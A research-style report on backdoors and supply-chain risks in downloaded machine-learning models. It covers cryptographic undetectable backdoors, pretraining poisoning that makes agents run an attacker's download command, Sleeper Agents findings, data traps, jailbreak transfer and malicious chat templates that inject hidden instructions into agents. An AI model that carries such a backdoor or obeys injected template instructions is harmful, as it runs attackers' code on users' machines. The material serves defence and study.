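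The backdoored circuit contains a 2λ-bit number r. It feeds part of each input into a pseudorandom generator and switches to the malicious behaviour only if the output is r. If r is truly random, almost certainly no seed produces it, because there are only 2^λ seeds but 2^(2λ) possible values of r. The circuit then behaves exactly like the clean one, and after obfuscation nobody can tell them apart. If the supplier instead computed r from a seed it knows, the backdoor works, but no efficient program can distinguish this r from a random one. An inspector therefore cannot tell the model with the working backdoor from the clean model. Kalavasis and colleagues add a signature check, which also makes the backdoor non-replicable.

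| Construction | Models covered | What the inspector may see | Can observers copy it? | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature (2022) | Any classifier | Inputs and outputs | No | One-way functions exist |
| Random Fourier features (2022) | One hidden layer, with random features | The whole model | Yes | Lattice problems are hard |
| Obfuscation (2024) | Any network, if the supplier obfuscates it | The whole model | No for classifiers; open for language models | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist |

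Text has no low-order bits in which to hide a key, so for language models Kalavasis and colleagues also assume a steganographic function, which hides a string of bits in a prompt without changing its apparent meaning. They suggest that deliberate typing errors could do this, but do not build such a function. The delivered model would contain both an honest and a malicious language model, and the hidden bits would determine which one responds.

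Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions purely theoretical. A customer who receives weights, unlike an API customer, can also defend against them easily by refusing obfuscated models. Published language models normally come as weights for a known architecture, and a network converted from a circuit of logic gates would not fit such an architecture.

### Proving how the service trained the model

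A customer could instead ask the service to prove how it made the model. Cryptographic methods let one party convince another that it ran a particular program on particular data, without the other repeating the work. For training, the customer would specify the data and the training program, and the service would return the weights with a proof that they came from that program and data.

The attack on random Fourier features shows why the proof must also cover the random numbers. The dishonest company in that attack ran the right program on the right data, so it could have proved that and still delivered a model with a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues list three remedies. The customer can supply the random numbers along with the data, the service can prove that it drew them correctly, or a group of servers can generate them jointly by a protocol that is safe as long as at least one server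 is honest.

In 2022, proving that a model had been trained by a stated procedure took considerably more computing than the training itself. This is a problem for customers who outsource training because they cannot afford the computing. Goldwasser and colleagues, writing that year, hoped the technology would mature but considered its limited scope a more serious problem. The proof works when the service only rents out computing power. If the customer also relies on the service's expertise to choose the data and the method, the service can poison the data and still truthfully prove that it followed its own procedure.

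Hardware attestation replaces the mathematical proof with a record signed by a chip. The chip runs the training program in a protected area and signs a record of which program it loaded. The customer has to trust the chip's maker and hope that nobody has broken into the protected area or extracted the signing key. Attestation has the same gaps as a cryptographic proof unless the record also covers the data and the source of the random numbers. Neither method can help with an existing model whose training produced no proof or signed record.

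### Making a backdoor harmless

A customer who cannot find a backdoor may still be able to stop it from working. One method is smoothing, in which the customer makes many copies of an input x, adds different random noise to each, runs the model h on them and averages the answers. If the backdoor depends on a delicate change to the input, the noise should destroy that change.

For models whose outputs lie between −1 and 1, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that the averaged model h̄ satisfies

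|h̄(x) − h̄(x′)| ≤ (e√2/σ) · ‖x − x′‖

where σ is the strength of the noise and e is about 2.718. Changing the input by much less than σ therefore cannot change the answer much, whatever the supplier did to the model. The price is accuracy, since stronger noise blurs the model's answers. The proof that accuracy stays acceptable requires the true answers to vary smoothly with the input, although the customer can also just test the averaged model on its own data. Smoothing also takes computing time. By the bound in the paper, an average within 0.1 of the exact value with 95 per cent confidence needs about 740 runs of the model per input, and one within 0.01 needs about 74,000.

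An attacker who knows σ can design a backdoor that uses larger changes, or use error-correcting codes so that the signature survives the noise. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a simpler attack. An attacker who wants a wrong answer for one particular person can corrupt the model's answers for every input close to that person's. The average of those answers will be smooth but still wrong, and the model's overall accuracy will hardly change.

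Their own method queries the model at random points far from the original input. They compare it to handwashing, which removes germs without anyone having to see them. It is based on an old technique for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program for adding numbers gives wrong answers on 15 per cent of inputs, scattered at random. To add x and y, a user can pick a random number u, have the program compute x + u and y − u, and then have it add the two results, which cancels out u. Each attempt uses the program three times, so at most about 45 per cent of attempts contain an error, and the majority answer over many attempts is almost certainly right.

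For a model that predicts a number from n features, the customer picks two random points on a straight line with the input it cares about. It gets the model's predictions at those points and extends the line through those predictions to estimate the value at the input. It repeats this with other pairs and takes the median of the estimates. The attacker may have corrupted the model's predictions at and near that input, but the customer queries points that look like ordinary random inputs, and its accuracy test has already shown that the model is right on most of those.

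The method works only if the true relationship is close to linear and the customer knows how the inputs are distributed (the proof assumes they are spread evenly over a convex region). It also magnifies ordinary errors. In the basic version, keeping the final error to at most δ requires the model's own error to be at most δ/(20n) on most inputs, where n is the number of features. With 100 features and a tolerance of 0.1, that limit is 0.00005, which few models of real data will meet. A refined version does somewhat better if the noise in the true answers is benign. Goldwasser and colleagues also give versions for polynomials, where the errors grow faster, and for certain functions of yes-or-no inputs, such as shallow decision trees.

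These conditions depend on the customer's problem, not on the supplier, so the guarantee holds however malicious the supplier is. The basic method has the advantage of needing no labelled data beyond the accuracy test, but a customer whose problem is nearly linear could usually train its own model at little cost. Nobody has shown that face recognition or language has the necessary structure. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that such techniques could one day work on real systems.

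### What scanners find in open-weight language models

Developers who download a language model today mostly have to rely on scanners, which look for traces that known kinds of backdoor leave in a model's weights or behaviour. Microsoft's *Trigger in the Haystack* scanner has produced one of the better results. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), it gets the model to reproduce poisoned training examples it has memorised, looks for strings that recur in them, and ranks these as possible triggers by their effect on the model. It works without advance knowledge of the trigger or the attacker's aim.

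On models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights, the scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors (87.8 per cent) that produce a fixed output, and flagged none of 13 clean models. For backdoors that make a model write insecure code, where the output varies, it reconstructed a working trigger in most but not all of six models. Thirteen clean models are too few to show that false alarms are rare, because a scanner that wrongly flags a fifth of clean models would still have about a 5 per cent chance of flagging none of 13.

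The scanner's main premise also seems to fail for some backdoors. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the premise on a model with a hidden obsession with Harry Potter. Of 512 texts the model generated without any prompt, only one related to the backdoor. The paper did not test the complete scanner, but a scanner that learns from such texts would have had very little to work with. The paper's own method, which compares the suspect model with a second one, made that single text stand out. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a published Chinese model, the method singled out politically sensitive topics about China, which the paper attributes to deliberate censorship training. Such a finding may matter to a developer even though no intruder was involved.

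Other scanners compare a model's weights before and after fine-tuning, so customers of a fine-tuning service can use them if they have both versions. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports that one such measure wrongly flagged two of six clean models. Both had trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, so each training step changed their weights less. The threshold, however, came from models that had all trained in the same way. Once corrected for the overall size of the weight changes, the measure flagged none of the six and still caught every backdoored model in a run of 50 suspects. The margin was narrower on models other than the one used for development, and the threshold for one of them, Qwen, was based on a single clean model.

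Checking a model for backdoors is harder when the scanner has no clean version to compare it with. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes an initial test on three backdoored and five clean models. The scanner rated clean models as suspicious because it had found unexplained anomalies. During development, even a harmless tutorial on base64, a common way of encoding data as text, triggered an alarm.

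Developers can also screen prompts while the product is running. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) does this for a less common type of language model, which fills in blanks throughout a text instead of writing from left to right. On clean models, the screen wrongly flagged 5.2 to 7.6 per cent of prompts, which would mean 520 to 760 false alarms a day for a product that receives 10,000 prompts daily. *TokenScanner* (2026), which checks small add-on files for image generators, flagged 96.55 per cent of the backdoored files but also 10.95 per cent of the clean ones.

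Even a much lower false-alarm rate would be a problem if backdoors are rare. Suppose that one in 1,000 models on a hub has a backdoor, and a scanner finds 87.8 per cent of backdoors and wrongly flags 5 per cent of clean models. Scanning all 1,000 would produce about 50 false alarms and probably one real find. The most useful scanners therefore name a candidate trigger, which the developer can put into a prompt to see whether the model misbehaves. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* describes naming the trigger as harder than detecting that something is wrong.

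## Faults that pass from a pre-trained model into its fine-tuned versions

Fine-tuning often fails to remove a backdoor from a downloaded model, because it changes the weights only as much as needed to fit the new examples, and ordinary examples never contain the backdoor's trigger. Accidental weaknesses pass to the fine-tuned model in a similar way. Fine-tuning can also weaken the supplier's safety training.

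### Why clean data leave a backdoor in place

A neural network consists of many small units. A common type computes

h = max(0, w·x + b)

where x is the unit's input, w its weights and b an adjustable constant. If h is above zero, one step of training changes the unit to

w′ = w − η·g·x and b′ = b − η·g

where η is the step size and g is how fast the model's error grows as h increases. If w·x + b is negative, h is zero and the step changes neither w nor b.

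Suppose an attacker sets a unit's weights so that it responds only to a yellow sticker. Its output is zero on every clean photograph, so fine-tuning on any number of clean photographs doesn't change those weights, although some training programs shrink all weights slightly at every step, which slowly weakens the unit. The layers that receive the unit's output do change, and they may come to treat its signal differently. A backdoor can therefore survive fine-tuning but become weaker or have an effect the attacker didn't intend.

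### From US signs to Swedish signs

In the last of their BadNets experiments, Gu and colleagues tested whether a backdoor survives fine-tuning. An attacker publishes a backdoored model for US traffic signs, and a developer downloads it and adapts it to Swedish ones. The Swedish signs fall into five classes instead of three, so the developer adds two outputs and retrains the last three layers from scratch on clean Swedish photographs. The earlier layers, which pick out shapes and colours, stay frozen. This was a popular way to adapt image models at the time, but it helped the attacker because the neurons that respond to the trigger are in the frozen layers.

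| Swedish model derived from | Clean signs correct (%) | Triggered signs correct (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest US model | 72.7 | 70.2 | 2.5 |
| Backdoored US model | 74.9 | 61.6 | 13.3 |
| Backdoored US model, strengthened 20 times | 68.3 | 45.1 | 23.2 |
| Backdoored US model, strengthened 100 times | 59.4 | 30.8 | 28.6 |

A developer who compared the first two models on clean signs would have chosen the one with the backdoor. The neurons that had responded only to the trigger in the US model still did so in the Swedish one. The attack was much cruder on Swedish signs, though. The attacker could choose which wrong label the US model gave, but aimed only to cause errors in the Swedish model, which still got most triggered signs right. Some of its errors were unrelated to the backdoor, since the trigger also cut the honestly derived model's accuracy on warning signs from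 68.1 to 50.8 per cent.

The 25 per cent drop reported in the paper's abstract comes from a strengthened version of the attack, in which the attacker multiplies the weights leading into the trigger neurons by some factor before publishing the US model. With a factor of 20, accuracy on triggered signs is 25 points below that of the honestly derived model. Without strengthening, the gap is 8.6 points. Strengthening also lowers accuracy on clean signs, and at a factor of 100 the loss is so large that a developer who has any idea what a normal score is should notice.

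### How few poisoned documents suffice

Researchers soon took up the same question for language models. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) credits Kurita and colleagues' 2020 work on "weight poisoning" with showing that tampering with a pre-trained model can survive fine-tuning for a new task. That attack requires altering the model itself. But most of a language model's pre-training text comes from the public web, so an outsider may be able to plant a backdoor by publishing documents, without the supplier knowing.

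Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how many documents it takes to poison a model. The study was a collaboration between Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. Larger models generally got more text. Half of the runs used about 20 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) per weight, and the rest, all on the two smaller model sizes, used half or double that. The researchers mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a certain phrase.

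The measure of success was perplexity, or how unpredictable a text is. A rise of more than 50 after the trigger meant visibly degraded text. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 in models of every size, while 100 documents did not work reliably in any of them. For the largest model, 250 documents were 0.00016 per cent of the training tokens. Earlier work had assumed an attacker who controls 0.1 per cent, which for that model would have meant about 155,000 documents of the same length.

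But the number of documents may never have been the main obstacle. Anthropic points out in its account of the study that attackers' main difficulty is getting a particular page into a training set, and that someone who could guarantee one page could make it longer. Souly and colleagues, however, cite an estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia's tokens, or about 0.27 per cent of one typical training set.

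Gibberish is also a convenient test because researchers can measure it right after pre-training. The study did not establish whether equally few documents could make a model do something more harmful, such as write insecure code, or whether they would be enough for models with far more than 13 billion weights. It also did not test whether the gibberish backdoor survives post-training, the further training that turns a raw language model into an assistant.

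In a side experiment, the researchers tried to remove another backdoor, which made models answer in German instead of English. Training on about 100 German questions with English answers cut the backdoor's success rate in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30 per cent, and similar training almost eliminated it in a smaller open model. But a developer can only write examples that counter a backdoor's effect if they know what that effect is. In one experiment, clean examples that didn't target the effect also brought a backdoor's success rate close to zero in a Llama model with 8 billion weights, but this took 100,000 examples, many more than a small developer is likely to have.

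### Backdoors that survive the training of an agent

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a backdoor planted during pre-training survives a full course of later training. They pre-trained models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens, 0.1 per cent of which came from poisoned documents. They then used only clean data to train the models as agents that run commands on a user's computer. The models were first trained to imitate example dialogues, then to prefer better answers over worse ones, and finally with rewards for completing command-line tasks.

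The backdoor made the agent issue a command that downloads and runs the attacker's program. One trigger was a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was a file path containing a company's name, which that company's own staff might well type into a request. The researchers ran the agent 32 times on each test prompt and counted a success if it issued the command at least once.

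| Weights in the model | Success with the file path (%) | Success with the rare string (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1 | 2.1 |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9 | 4.0 |
| 4 billion | 92.7 | 10.5 |

These figures cover 32 attempts, so they are higher than the risk in a single run. If every prompt were equally vulnerable, 92.7 per cent over 32 attempts would correspond to about 8 per cent per attempt, and 10.5 per cent to about one success in 290 attempts. These rates are still serious for a product that thousands of people use every day, since an attacker needs only one success.

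Clean training made the backdoor more effective. The attack's success rate was low straight after pre-training because the model had not yet learned the dialogue format in which the agent works. The rate jumped after the first stage of clean training and hardly changed in the other two. Ordinary tests did not reveal the backdoor. On clean command-line tasks, the poisoned 4-billion-weight agents did about as well as an unpoisoned one and never issued the attacker's command.

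The main result needed far more poisoned documents than the 250 in the earlier study, since 0.1 per cent came to about 500,000 by the paper's figures. With 2,500, one 4-billion-weight model still issued the command on 1.4 per cent of prompts containing the rare string. In another run with 20 times as many documents, the rate was only 0.8 per cent, so differences at this level are probably noise, although neither model issued the command without the string.

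The attack succeeded consistently more often as model size increased, and Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable, though this extrapolates from models with at most 4 billion weights. The experiment also left out the training on high-quality text that many suppliers add between pre-training and post-training. Because nobody can guarantee clean web data, Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to control what the agent does by running it with few permissions in an isolated environment and asking a person to confirm risky commands. A downstream developer can do all of this without knowing the trigger.

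Other backdoors have survived fine-tuning less well. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) planted a backdoor that makes a model reveal a product's hidden instructions, then fine-tuned the model to sort news articles. The backdoor still worked about 40 per cent of the time. The model sorted 91.55 per cent of articles correctly, against 91.68 per cent for one fine-tuned from a clean base, so its accuracy would not have exposed the backdoor.

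The effect of later training also seems to depend on what the backdoor does. Souly and colleagues report that in earlier work by Zhang and colleagues, backdoors that produce gibberish survived post-training, while most of those that unlock harmful answers did not. A plausible reason is that safety training teaches models to refuse harmful requests, which directly counters the second kind of backdoor, but does not cover gibberish. But *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) cites the 2024 *Sleeper Agents* experiments, in which backdoors that insert vulnerable code remained active even after reinforcement learning meant to make the model harmless.

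Huang and colleagues tried to remove backdoors by adding new ones. Without knowing the original backdoor, a defender trains a second one, with a known trigger, into the model and then trains it out, hoping to remove both. In 115 experiments on an agent with 8 billion weights, adding the second backdoor alone erased about 56 per cent of the originals. The paper lists the rest as 19 whose trigger now set off the second backdoor's action, 10 that partly survived and 15 that survived intact. These are probably percentages, because together with the 56 per cent they add up to 100.

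Training the model to remove the defender's backdoor then brought the original backdoor's success rate below 5 per cent in 35 of 40 runs. This is much more reliable than ordinary fine-tuning, but a developer who doesn't know the original trigger can't tell whether their model is one of the exceptions. Attackers can also plant several backdoors at once. In tests of this, adding the defender's backdoor erased only about 36 per cent of them.

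### Base models that record the developer's data

Running a downloaded model on one's own machines normally keeps the fine-tuning data private. In the attacks by Song and colleagues, data leaked because the customer ran malicious training code. *Privacy Backdoors* (Feng and Tramèr, 2024) showed that an attacker who has tampered with the base model's weights can make data leak even when the developer's code is sound.

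Their "data trap" uses the same update rule that lets a backdoor survive. The attacker sets the weights of one unit so that only a few training examples will activate it. When one does, training subtracts η·g·x from w and η·g from b. The attacker knows the original values, so anyone who passes the fine-tuned weights back to the attacker also hands over the training example:

(w′ − w) / (b′ − b) = x

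If a second example later activated the unit, its data would mix with that of the first. Feng and Tramèr therefore designed the trap so that the first update switches the unit off. Its output is then zero for every example, so the rest of fine-tuning doesn't change the stored data. The switch-off fails if the model happens to classify the captured example correctly. With ten classes this should happen about one time in ten, so the 64 traps in a small image classifier could capture about 58 pictures at best. Most of the reconstructed pictures shown in the paper are indistinguishable from the originals. More elaborate traps recovered dozens of examples from image and text transformers, the type of network behind most current language models.

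The attacker needs the fine-tuned weights for this, so developers who publish their version or ship it inside an app are the most exposed. An attacker who can only query the fine-tuned model can still learn with certainty whether a particular record was in the training data, and can recover whole examples from simple models. Even learning that a record was included can be a serious breach. If a hospital fine-tunes a model on its patients' records, for example, it reveals that the person was a patient there.

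Differential privacy is the standard protection. It adds noise during training so that including or leaving out one record can change the probability of any result by at most a factor of about e^ε. A smaller ε gives stronger protection but requires more noise, which reduces accuracy. Some developers have therefore accepted values above 9, where the factor exceeds 8,100, on the assumption that real attacks fall far short of the theoretical limit. Feng and Tramèr's attack came close to that limit, so a developer who doesn't trust the base model should not rely on a large ε.

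The experiments cover classifiers whose developers retrain all the weights. Many developers now use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights and freezes the originals. A trap in frozen weights could not store anything, but Feng and Tramèr did not test whether an attacker could get around this.

Attacks that are easier to carry out reveal less. Wen, Marchyok and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy Backdoors*, a separate paper with the same main title, prepared base models so that an attacker who can only query the fine-tuned model can tell much more reliably whether a record was in the fine-tuning data. They tested language models and models that link images to text. A survey, *Privacy in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (2024), describes another method, PreCurious, which prepares the base model so that fine-tuning takes longer. The model is then trained on the private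 data more times and memorises more of it.

### Inputs crafted on the public base model

Adversarial examples need no tampering with the model, but a public base model makes them easier to produce. Many image classifiers have the form

F(x) = c(φ(x))

where φ, the encoder, turns a picture into a list of numbers and c assigns a label to that list. A developer typically downloads φ, adds its own c and fine-tunes one or both. The developer may keep the result secret, but an attacker can download the same φ and search for a small change to x that greatly changes φ(x). If fine-tuning has altered φ only a little, the changed input will probably also confuse the developer's model.

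*With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (2025) tested adversarial attacks on 352 image models, fine-tuned in four ways from 21 families of public base models. For an attacker, having the base model's weights was as useful as having all the other information about how the developer had built the target. Developers therefore gain little protection from hiding their fine-tuning details if they announce which base model they used.

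The problem also affects models that don't work with images. *SW-ProxyCE* (2026) describes the same risk for models that interpret electrical signals from the brain, and points out that one public encoder can expose many independently built products. For language models, the risk includes jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give answers its safety training should prevent. *One Leak Away* (2025) found that signals inside the pre-trained model predict which jailbreaks will also work on its fine-tuned versions. An attacker can therefore use the public model to prepare an attack before accessing the product.

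Shared ancestry helps the attacker but is not necessary. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes images crafted on several public models that also fooled closed commercial models with no known common ancestor, so using a closed base model does not fully protect a developer. A failed attack is also weak evidence of safety. In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026), shared pre-training strongly affected whether an attack transferred, and a low success rate sometimes meant only that the attacker had started from an unsuitable model. Developers who want a meaningful test should craft the inputs on the base model they used.

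Such a test takes little effort, since the developer already has the base model, but fixing the faults it finds is harder. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) aims to harden an encoder once so that it stays robust in every later use, without losing accuracy. If that works, it would be best to harden the shared encoder, because otherwise each downstream developer would have to repeat the work.

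### Safety training that wears off

Suppliers usually train language models to refuse harmful requests before releasing them. Fine-tuning can undo part of this training, even when every new example is harmless. For example, if a firm builds a support assistant by fine-tuning a model on thousands of helpful replies to customers, none of which is a refusal, the assistant may answer questions the original model would have refused.

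Fine-tuning on clean data can weaken a model's refusals while leaving a backdoor intact, even though the data trigger neither. This is probably because a backdoor can sit in units that stay inactive on ordinary inputs, while refusing and answering share much of the same machinery. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) summarises several explanations for the weakened refusals from earlier research. Safety training acts mainly on the first few tokens of a reply, so a model that learns to open every reply helpfully may lose the opening that leads to a refusal. The changes it makes are also concentrated in a small share of the weights, and further training tends to return the model towards the behaviour it learned in its much longer pre-training.

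How much fine-tuning on harmless examples weakens a model's safety depends heavily on the examples chosen. According to *Safety Offset Learning* (2026), He and colleagues showed in 2024 that safety declines when the harmless examples resemble harmful ones inside the model. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports that, across three models that take sound as input and four harmless datasets, the success rate of jailbreaks rose from single digits to as much as 87.12 per cent. The highest rate came from examples filtered by their proximity to harmful ones, and a typical dataset should do less damage. But a developer who checks a dataset only for harmful content cannot tell where in this range it falls.

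### What the developer inherits and what it causes

| Fault | Where it comes from | Present before fine-tuning? | What the developer can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor in the base model | Inherited from a malicious supplier, an intruder or poisoned web text | Yes, though it may not work yet | Choose the source carefully and limit what the product can do |
| Data trap | Inherited, but filled by the developer's own training | Yes, but empty | Avoid untrusted base models for private data |
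| Weakness to adversarial inputs | Inherited, with nobody at fault | Yes | Test with inputs crafted on the base model |
| Weakened safety training | Caused by the developer's fine-tuning | No | Repeat the safety tests after every fine-tuning run |
| Backdoor in the fine-tuning data | Let in by the developer, planted by whoever supplied the examples | No | Check who wrote the examples |

The last of these requires few poisoned examples. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's API, between 50 and 90 were enough to make the German backdoor work more than 80 per cent of the time, whether the dataset held 1,000 or 100,000 examples. One dishonest contractor could write that many in a day or two, and buying more clean data from other people would not make them less effective.

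A developer can find out whether a fault is inherited by running the same test on the base model and the fine-tuned version. This works well for refusals. If the base model refuses a set of harmful requests and the fine-tuned version answers them, the fine-tuning caused the change. For backdoors, the comparison works only once somebody has found the trigger, and a backdoor like the one in Hu and colleagues' agents may have almost no effect in the base model until training on clean data teaches the model the right format. The supplier's published safety results describe the model before the developer changed it, so they cannot replace tests of the finished product.

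## Model files that run code on the developer's machine

The backdoors and data traps described so far sit in a model's weights. A downloaded model can also do harm through the files around the weights, some of which can contain a program that runs on the developer's computer. The program may run as soon as the developer opens the model, and it can usually do whatever the developer's account can do, such as read saved passwords, copy source code or install more software.

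### Pickle files, repository code and chat templates

Pickle is Python's built-in way of saving an object, such as a trained model, to a file. Because it has to handle almost any kind of object, the file holds a sequence of instructions for rebuilding the object, which Python carries out when it loads the file. In *DITTO*, a paper about a new scanner for such files, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) sort the risky instructions into three groups. Some import a function from a Python library, some call it with values from the file, and some alter an existing object. A harmless model file may import the function that creates an array of numbers and call it with the array's dimensions. A malicious one may import the function that passes commands to the operating system and call it with the attacker's command. Python runs both in the same way, and the model may work normally afterwards.

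The second route is code in the repository, the folder on the model hub that holds a model's files. A model with an unusual design may need code that the loading library lacks, so the publisher can add Python files and point to them in the model's configuration. Hugging Face's libraries are supposed to run these files only if the developer turns on a setting called trust_remote_code. Doing so runs a stranger's code, which may have nothing to do with the model. Some publishers instead ask the user to run a script. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a fake copy of an OpenAI release whose publisher did this.

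Language models also come with a chat template, a small program that joins the product's instructions, the user's messages and the model's earlier replies into the single continuous text that the model reads. The template follows the format the model learned in training, and the runtime (the software that runs the model) applies it before every reply.

An attacker can write a chat template that tries to break out of the template language and run commands on the developer's computer. Ecosyste.ms' *gguf chat template exploit analysis* records a 2024 search of public models for such templates, after a flaw was found in how one Python runtime handled them. Many runtimes now restrict what a template can do, but a template can still do harm within those limits by adding sentences to the conversation that reach the model but are never shown to the user. The security company Pillar Security described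 this method in July 2025 in *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level*. Its *From Discovery to Large Scale Validation* reports a later test with Fujitsu researchers on 18 models and four runtimes.

### What safetensors removes and what it leaves

A file in the safetensors format contains only tensors, the blocks of numbers that make up the weights, and a header that lists their names, sizes and positions. It has no instructions to run, so loading it cannot call a function an attacker chose. The loader also rejects the file unless the listed tensors exactly fill the rest of it, so nothing can be hidden after them.

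GGUF, the usual format for running language models locally, also holds data rather than instructions for loading it, but it is less strict. Runtimes read the parts of the file that the header points to and ignore the rest, so an attacker can append a whole program after the last tensor. Loading the model doesn't run the program, but the program ends up on the user's disk as part of the file.

Neither format protects against the other two routes. A safetensors model still has a chat template, normally in a separate file, and its repository may still contain Python code. A backdoor in the weights also survives, because the format stores whatever numbers the publisher supplies. The software that reads a data file can also have flaws. Suiche's *Bleeding Llama* (2026), a post that the researcher's AI agent wrote, analyses one in how Ollama, a popular runtime, processed GGUF files. The flaw could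 leak the program's memory.

Pickle remains common despite these alternatives. Qin and colleagues looked at 10,023 Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, each with more than 1,000 downloads a month. They found that 929 of the repositories (9.3 per cent) contained pickle-based model files, 9,544 in total. The publishers included OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM, and the most popular file had 7.2 million downloads a month.

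Developers who need such a file can use a restricted loader, which allows only functions on a list of safe ones. PyTorch has used one by default since version 2.6. But some harmless models need functions that are not on the list. Qin and colleagues cite an evaluation of another restricted loader, PickleBall, which failed to load 51 of 252 harmless models, including 36 from the YOLO family of object detectors. Developers whose models won't load have a strong incentive to turn the protection off.

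### The November 2026 scan of Hugging Face

On 26 November 2026, a researcher who publishes as Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face for his security project, malspark. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports that five of them were malicious. All five contained GGUF files, and they came from two accounts that advertised "uncensored" models, which are models altered to refuse fewer requests. The download counts for each account come from *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (ThreatRoundup, 2026).

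| | Mir2k | timdedid |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious repositories | 2 | 3 |
| Downloads by 27 November | 1,946 | 482 |
| What the attacker added | A Windows program after the weights, and later a malicious template | A malicious template |
| What has to happen for the attack to work | The user runs a command that the model prints | The model obeys, and an agent has permission to run commands |

The program in the Mir2k files is a remote access trojan, which lets its operator control the computer from afar. It can steal browser passwords, record keystrokes, watch through the webcam and use an idle machine to mine cryptocurrency. The trojan cannot start by itself, so the template tells the model to begin every answer with a line of PowerShell, the Windows command language. When run, that line extracts the trojan from the model file and starts it. A user who mistakes the line for part of a helpful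 answer may paste it into a terminal.

The timdedid template activates only when the user's message contains a common two-word phrase. It then adds a fake system instruction for an AI agent to download a script and run it in a hidden window. Düzgün could not recover the script, so what it did is unknown.

Malspark's headline refers to more than 2,400 victims, but Düzgün notes in the text that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. One person may download a file several times, and automated systems download models too. Düzgün therefore treats the 2,428 downloads as an upper limit on the number of affected users. The number of affected users could still be higher, since a firm can download a model once and copy it to many machines.

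The number of infections is unknown and could be far lower than the 1,946 downloads. Mir2k uploaded its files with clean templates on 22 and 24 November, then replaced the templates on 26 November with ones that prompt the user to start the trojan. Anyone who downloaded a file before then has the trojan on disk but not the prompt. The published figures don't show how many downloads came before the change. Even after the change, an infection required someone to run the command on Windows.

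Reports disagree about when Hugging Face disabled the repositories. Düzgün described all five as still online on 27 November. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reported on 28 November that Hugging Face had already disabled them, and gave a total of 2,807 downloads as of that day. The Hong Kong article *免費本地AI藏致命木馬* (黃) gives the same total but dates the full removal to 29 November. Hugging Face most likely disabled the repositories between malspark's report on the 27th and Faisal's article on the 28th. The later date may come from a check that found them already gone, like the one on the 29th reported in KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026).

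KIberblick, a German site about AI, also found a copy of one timdedid model still available from Ollama's public library, with 173 downloads. The file's hash, a fingerprint computed from its contents, matched the one malspark had published, so the two files are identical. This shows that removing a model from one hub doesn't remove it from others. The hash match is not an independent analysis of what the file does.

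By Faisal's account, only 226,310 of the 3.27 million repositories held GGUF files, so five is about one in 45,000 of those. The rate across all repositories, about one in 655,000, understates the problem. Another audit, *Canary*, reports 24 malicious templates in about 185,000 GGUF models, or one in 7,700. Its definition of malicious is broader and includes templates that suppress content or rewrite answers depending on what the user typed, and the claim that it had no false positives comes from the tool's own maker. Both audits covered poisoned templates, and malspark's also covered hidden bytes, but neither measures how many models on the hub contain harmful pickle instructions or repository code. A scan on one day also misses whatever Hugging Face has already taken down.

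### A safety setting that did not hold

Some versions of diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image-generating models, could run code from a repository even when developers left trust_remote_code off and expected the code not to run. The security company Zafran disclosed several ways around the setting on 27 July 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*. The library has about seven million downloads a month.

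Diffusers had flaws that let custom code get past its check because it checked for the code at one point and loaded it at another. In one flaw, the loader built a file name from an empty setting and looked for a file with that name. The check followed a different path through the program and missed that file, so a repository containing one passed the check and its code then ran.

A second flaw was that the library fetched the model's configuration twice, checking the first copy but acting on the second. An attacker who changed the configuration between the two fetches, which were about 0.3 seconds apart in Zafran's tests, could get unchecked code to run. This worked only on a first download, when the developer's machine had no stored copy. One attempt against one developer would usually fail, but the owner of a popular repository could switch the configuration back and forth until some downloads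 fetched the safe version first and the malicious one second.

Zafran also described three variants with the same cause, one of which skipped the check when a developer loaded a model from a local folder. It had reported the first two flaws on 19 March. On 1 May, Hugging Face released a corrected version, diffusers 0.38.0, which moved the check to the step that loads the code. The public disclosure in July came almost three months after the fix. Zafran also found a similar flaw in the transformers library and says Hugging Face has acknowledged it.

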